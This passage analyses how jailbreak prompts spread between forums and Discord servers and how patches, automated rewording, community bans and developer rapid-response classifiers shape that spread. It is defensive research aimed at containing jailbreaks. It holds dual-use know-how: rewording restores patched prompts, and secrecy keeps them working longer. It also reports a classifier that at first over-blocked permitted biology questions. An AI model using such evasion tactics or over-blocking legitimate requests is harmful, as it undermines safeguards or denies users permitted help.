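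The model attributed about 46 posts in the other four communities to the influence of every 100 memes posted on The_Donald, but only about four to every 100 posted on /pol/. /pol/ had 19 times as many posts, however, so its total influence elsewhere was still larger, at roughly 69,000 posts against 38,000. Zannettou's thesis, *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019), gives a slightly lower figure for /pol/ and reports that most memes posted there never spread to the other communities.

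The same method could show which boards and servers matter most for jailbreaks, with prompt families in place of groups of images. A small board might be the source of prompts on many others, while prompts from a huge one mostly stay there. But data would be scarce. Zannettou and colleagues had an average of about 250 posts per group of images, whereas Shen and colleagues' collection averages no more than 11 prompts per family.

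Hidden sources are also a problem. If two boards both take prompts from a private Discord server and one is usually a day faster, the model will tend to show the faster board influencing the slower one. Researchers could check for this by comparing small differences in wording, since a version that exists only on the slower board can't have come from the faster one.

A Hawkes process of this kind also assumes simple contagion, because each post adds the same amount to the rate of later posts, however many came before it. To look for reinforcement, researchers would have to compare it with a model in which several posts together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. For example, they could check whether prompts posted on both Reddit and Discord reach FlowGPT more often than the separate effects of the two platforms predict. They would also have to account for quality, since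 a prompt that works unusually well is likely to appear on all three platforms.

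## What do patches, new variants and bans do to the spread?

A patch disables a jailbreak prompt for everyone at once, so how many people get to use it depends on how fast it spreads before then. Patching sooner therefore helps whether jailbreaks spread by simple or complex contagion. Closing the communities that share them is riskier, because members who regroup in private may keep a prompt working for longer.

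### A deadline that everyone shares

Suppose ten people use a prompt, and the number of users doubles every three days. There are 40 users by day 6 and 160 by day 12. If the developer patches on day 6 instead of day 12, 120 fewer people use it.

In Wan and colleagues' model, the time of influence, *T*, starts for each person when they adopt. If *T* is five days, someone who adopts on day 10 influences contacts until day 15. A patch on day 12 would cut that person's influence to two days, but would not affect the influence of someone who adopted on day 0, which had already ended on day 5.

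In their model, a short *T* favours clustered networks, because a contagion on a random network dies out unless each adopter has time to persuade enough people alone. A patch shortens that time only for people who adopt late. If everyone has eight contacts and exposes each of them once a day until the patch, someone who adopts 12 days before it needs a 1.3% chance of success per exposure to recruit one new user on average, while someone who adopts two days before it needs a 7.4% chance. A prompt with a 3% chance would therefore grow through random ties for about a week. When it stopped growing, its spread on a clustered network would have little time left to catch up.

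When all routes face the same deadline, the date determines which one reaches the most users. The table compares three invented cases. On a clustered ring, adoption spreads only from the edges of the group that has already adopted, so it gains a fixed number of users per day.

| Route | Users on day 1 | Users on day 6 | Users on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One popular post that wins 100 users on the first day and none later | 100 | 100 | 100 |
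| Clustered ring, starting with 10 users and gaining 10 per day | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| Long ties, starting with 10 users and doubling every three days | 13 | 40 | 160 |

The jailbreak spreads most widely through the popular post if the patch comes early, through the clustered ring only if it comes around day 10, and through long ties if it comes late.

A prompt's short lifespan also limits its spread more when people need several exposures before they adopt it. Suppose prompts last five days on average, and a reader sees a new recommendation for the same prompt about once a week. If prompts fail and recommendations arrive at random, only 42% of the prompts will still work when the second recommendation arrives, and 17% when the third does. On a busy Discord server where recommendations arrive daily, the figures are 83% and 69%. So if people do need reinforcement, a tight group is more likely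 than scattered acquaintances to provide it before the prompt stops working.

### When secrecy pays

Developers may patch a popular jailbreak sooner. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak the highest score for discoverability if it is public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The company proposes to match its response to the severity, so posting a jailbreak publicly should raise its priority.

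A small group can therefore get more use out of a prompt than a large audience does. If a public post attracts 1,000 users and the developer patches the prompt five days later, they get 5,000 user-days in total. A Discord server of 50 people that kept a prompt working for 142 days, the time one family of prompts took to spread from Discord to Reddit, would get 7,100. The public post still reaches 20 times as many people, so which case is worse depends on what the 50 people do with the prompt.

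Hiding a jailbreak from people who monitor forums does not hide it from the model's developer, because everyone who uses it on the developer's model sends it to the developer's systems. A jailbreak with 50 users is still easier for the developer to miss than one with 1,000.

Secrecy could also mislead researchers. If prompts last longest in tight groups, the reason may be reinforcement, or it may be that members enforce a rule against leaks, which would make prompts last longer even if they spread by simple contagion.

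### Rewording a broken prompt

Shen and colleagues tested how well jailbreaks from 2023 kept working across three versions of GPT-3.5. They took 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and 129 from smaller ones, combined them with forbidden questions, and counted an attempt as a success if the model answered the question.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Large families, average success | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average success | Small families, best prompt |
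|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The June version made little difference, but in November the success rates of 39 of the 55 prompts from large families fell below 10%. The model refused to do a simple sum when the question came with one of these prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts. All three versions answered about 41% of the same questions with no jailbreak attached, so by November most of the old prompts made an answer less likely.

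The small families lost a little less than the large ones, as one would expect if popular prompts are more likely to be patched. Three prompts from the small families still worked more than 80% of the time, and two of those came from Discord. Three prompts are too few to show that secrecy protected them, and the small families may have differed in other ways.

Small wording changes undid much of the patch. Changing 5% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48% to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. The average success rate across the large families rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. Software made all the changes and usually needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on the original. In 2023, at least, people who had only a copied prompt could have repaired it without much skill.

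Users seem to have reworked their prompts as the models changed. The jailbreaks they posted were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released updates. The extra length may not have helped, since Shen and colleagues found no significant link between a prompt's length and its success.

The dates of the posts don't show that the November patch ended the spread. The original "Do Anything Now" family was last recorded on 11 October, almost four weeks before the release of the version that blocked most prompts. Five of the 11 large families still gained new posts after 6 November. Some of these posts may have been reworded versions that worked or prompts for other models, and some may have come from people who hadn't noticed that the prompt no longer worked.

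When someone repairs a prompt, lasting ties help the new version reach people who used the old one. Suppose the developer blocks a prompt on day 6, when it has 40 users, and two days later four of them share a version that works. If all 40 are on the same server, they can all switch on day 8, and if the number of users doubles every three days, there are 160 by day 14. If they found the prompt in anonymous threads and are no longer in contact, the new version starts with four users and reaches 160 only on day 24. Tight communities could therefore matter a great deal for jailbreaks even if nobody needs reinforcement to try one.

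### What counts as the same jailbreak

Counting exposures requires deciding which versions of a prompt count as the same one, and that choice can affect whether a contagion looks simple or complex. Suppose a reader sees three people recommend three slightly different versions of a prompt, then uses the last one. The reader adopted after one exposure if each version is counted separately, but after three if they are counted together. Counting versions separately tends to hide reinforcement in the data, while grouping them can make reinforcement appear where a reader ignored the first two versions and just liked the third.

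Gradual editing makes it hard to set a cut-off between a variant and a new prompt. If each person who passes on a prompt rewrites a random tenth of it, the seventh copy retains only about 48% of the original wording, although every copy closely resembles the one before. Shen and colleagues' algorithm might well have put the whole chain in one family if it had been given every copy. If the middle copies were on a private server, the last one would probably look like a new prompt.

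How researchers should group versions of a jailbreak depends on the question. To study reinforcement, they should group two versions if a recommendation for one makes readers more likely to use the other. To study patches, they should group versions that the same patch would stop. A technique may include hundreds of wordings and outlast all of them, as Inie and colleagues observed of the broader strategies behind jailbreaks. People then have more time to hear about the technique from a second or third contact than they have for any one prompt.

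### How fast developers respond

Developers have moved from blocking individual wordings towards blocking whole kinds of jailbreak. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer could learn from one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at a range of harmful requests. The researchers then used these imitations, along with harmless queries, to retrain a classifier that screens users' prompts.

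Across three models, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6%. It cut the success rate of variants it had not been trained on by 93.6%, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Filters that matched text patterns did well against the same kinds of attack but lost more of their effect on the variants, much as the 2023 safeguard did against reworded prompts.

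If attempts are independent, a 93.6% reduction means someone rewording a prompt needs about 16 times as many attempts to succeed. Real attackers might need fewer, because they can keep adjusting a prompt in response to the new classifier, whereas Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance. The method also depends on spotting the first successful attack, which the researchers assumed a developer could do by checking the model's answers afterwards. Retraining also has to continue, because Piet and colleagues found that a fixed detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first but 5.5% nine months later.

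The companies now search for jailbreaks themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one A100 chip for about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It planned to continue the search after release, and to reproduce, block and retest any jailbreak that people reported. The UK's AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks in the most capable GPT-5.6 model within hours.

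OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. It also describes a team that responds to new findings around the clock. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Old prompts should therefore seldom start working again and get another chance to spread when a new model comes out.

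Anthropic set up a similar system after the Fable 5 episode. It promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe cases as soon as it confirmed them. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the company also opened a programme on HackerOne, where researchers report security flaws.

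There seems to be no public figure for how long a patch usually takes. The best-documented case is Fable 5. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026 because of the jailbreak that Amazon had reported, and by 30 June Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks it. These 18 days are a poor guide to ordinary patches. Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone, was working with the government, and had strong reasons to hurry, but it also had to satisfy the government before it could restore access.

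Other jailbreaks may go unpatched for much longer. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December, relays a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of the company's chatbots still worked and that nobody was answering emails about it. In July, the researcher and several colleagues had described ways around the safeguards. If the complaint is accurate, a jailbreak can keep working for over four months after someone reports it, long enough for a second or third friend to recommend it.

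Cunningham and colleagues found during development and testing that bugs in the software around a classifier could create effective jailbreaks. These jailbreaks don't depend on wording, so fixing the bug should end them for good.

### Closing a community

Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, when it had more than 229,000 members, about 17 times as many as in Shen and colleagues' 2023 data. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that members received no warning. The notice cited Reddit's Rule 8, which usually concerns interference with the normal use of the site. X changed its terms, effective 15 January 2026, to forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls, and users who break the rule can lose their accounts. It is unclear from PiunikaWeb's account whether just posting a prompt for another company's model would break the rule.

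PiunikaWeb also reported that former members were filling Discord servers and moving prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no numbers. Evidence on the effects of such closures has to come from other communities.

*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) studied Reddit's closure of two hateful boards in 2015. More of their members left Reddit than expected, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The boards they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) studied two Reddit communities, The_Donald and Incels, that moved to their own websites. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but posts by The_Donald's users showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

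These results suggest that closing r/ChatGPTJailbreak reduced the number of casual readers who come across a jailbreak. They are weaker evidence about committed users, because a jailbreak prompt, unlike hate speech, is useful without an audience, and one former member with a saved file can restore a whole collection elsewhere.

Services that sell attacks are closer to jailbreaks in this respect. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied police action against "booters", websites that charge as little as a few dollars a month to knock someone offline by flooding their connection with traffic. Police seized 49 web addresses in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. Over half of the sites in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those in the second wave came back, typically within two days.

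The booters' new addresses received 80–90% less traffic than their old ones. Yet the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40% after the first wave and hardly at all after the second, and the effect lasted about six weeks at most. Customers could switch to booters that the police had missed, just as someone who loses a jailbreak forum can look for another.

Britain's National Crime Agency also tried to undermine trust by setting up fake booters that warned people who registered. Discussions among users suggested that the campaign as a whole had made them feel less safe. Fake jailbreak sellers might deter people in the same way, because buyers risk their money and perhaps their identity. Fake prompts would deter far fewer people, since a failed prompt usually wastes only a minute of their time.

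A ban can break up a centralized network. In October 2016 Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, closed its main section for booters. According to Vu and colleagues, customers dispersed among Discord and Telegram channels that each promoted one service, and no central site replaced the forum.

A similar split would greatly reduce the audience for each jailbreak. If a tenth of r/ChatGPTJailbreak's members moved to servers of 100 people each, they would fill 229 servers, and a prompt posted on one would start with 100 potential readers instead of 229,000. One person who belongs to two servers can carry the prompt across if a single exposure is enough, but it takes two such people if members need to hear from two others, so a ban would do more to contain a complex contagion. But members of each server would see more of one another, which could strengthen reinforcement, and developers would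 find it harder to see what members were sharing.

### Choosing where to intervene

The two accounts of spread recommend different priorities. The table compares the likely effects of three measures, and its entries are judgements.

| Measure | If one exposure is usually enough | If people need several | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing tight groups | Little effect, because prompts also travel by other routes | Large effect, but only if members don't regroup | Groups move somewhere harder to monitor |
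| Removing popular posts | Large effect if removal is quick | Large effect, because comments and votes disappear too | Readers may already have saved copies |
| Patching sooner | Fewer people use the prompt before it stops working | Fewer still, because second exposures come too late | Classifiers block more harmless requests |

In theory, closing tight groups looks most effective when reinforcement is strong. If one exposure almost never works but two nearly always do, scattering a group's members among strangers would stop the spread. But closing their server doesn't scatter them, because people who know one another can open a new one the same evening. Closing it may do more to interrupt the teaching of jailbreaking skills than to stop jailbreaks from spreading.

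Removing popular posts can work even when moderators are not especially fast. In the earlier forum example, each post had 2,000 readers and led to 20 users and one further post on average. If moderators removed every post after 1,000 people had read it, each would lead to half a further post on average. The chain would then die out after an average of two posts and 20 users. Moderators should also send the prompt to the developer, or the removal may only delay the patch.

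Patching sooner is the safest choice because it doesn't depend on knowing how people influence one another, but a hasty patch can also block legitimate questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable one. It then spent several weeks rewriting and retraining the classifier, and the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in tests. Most of the earlier diversions had therefore affected questions that the company was willing to let Fable 5 answer. A developer that rushes out a broad patch for every new jailbreak will similarly block or divert requests from people who have never used one.

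Developers can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak for those copies could spread even if people wait for two or three friends to recommend it before trying it.
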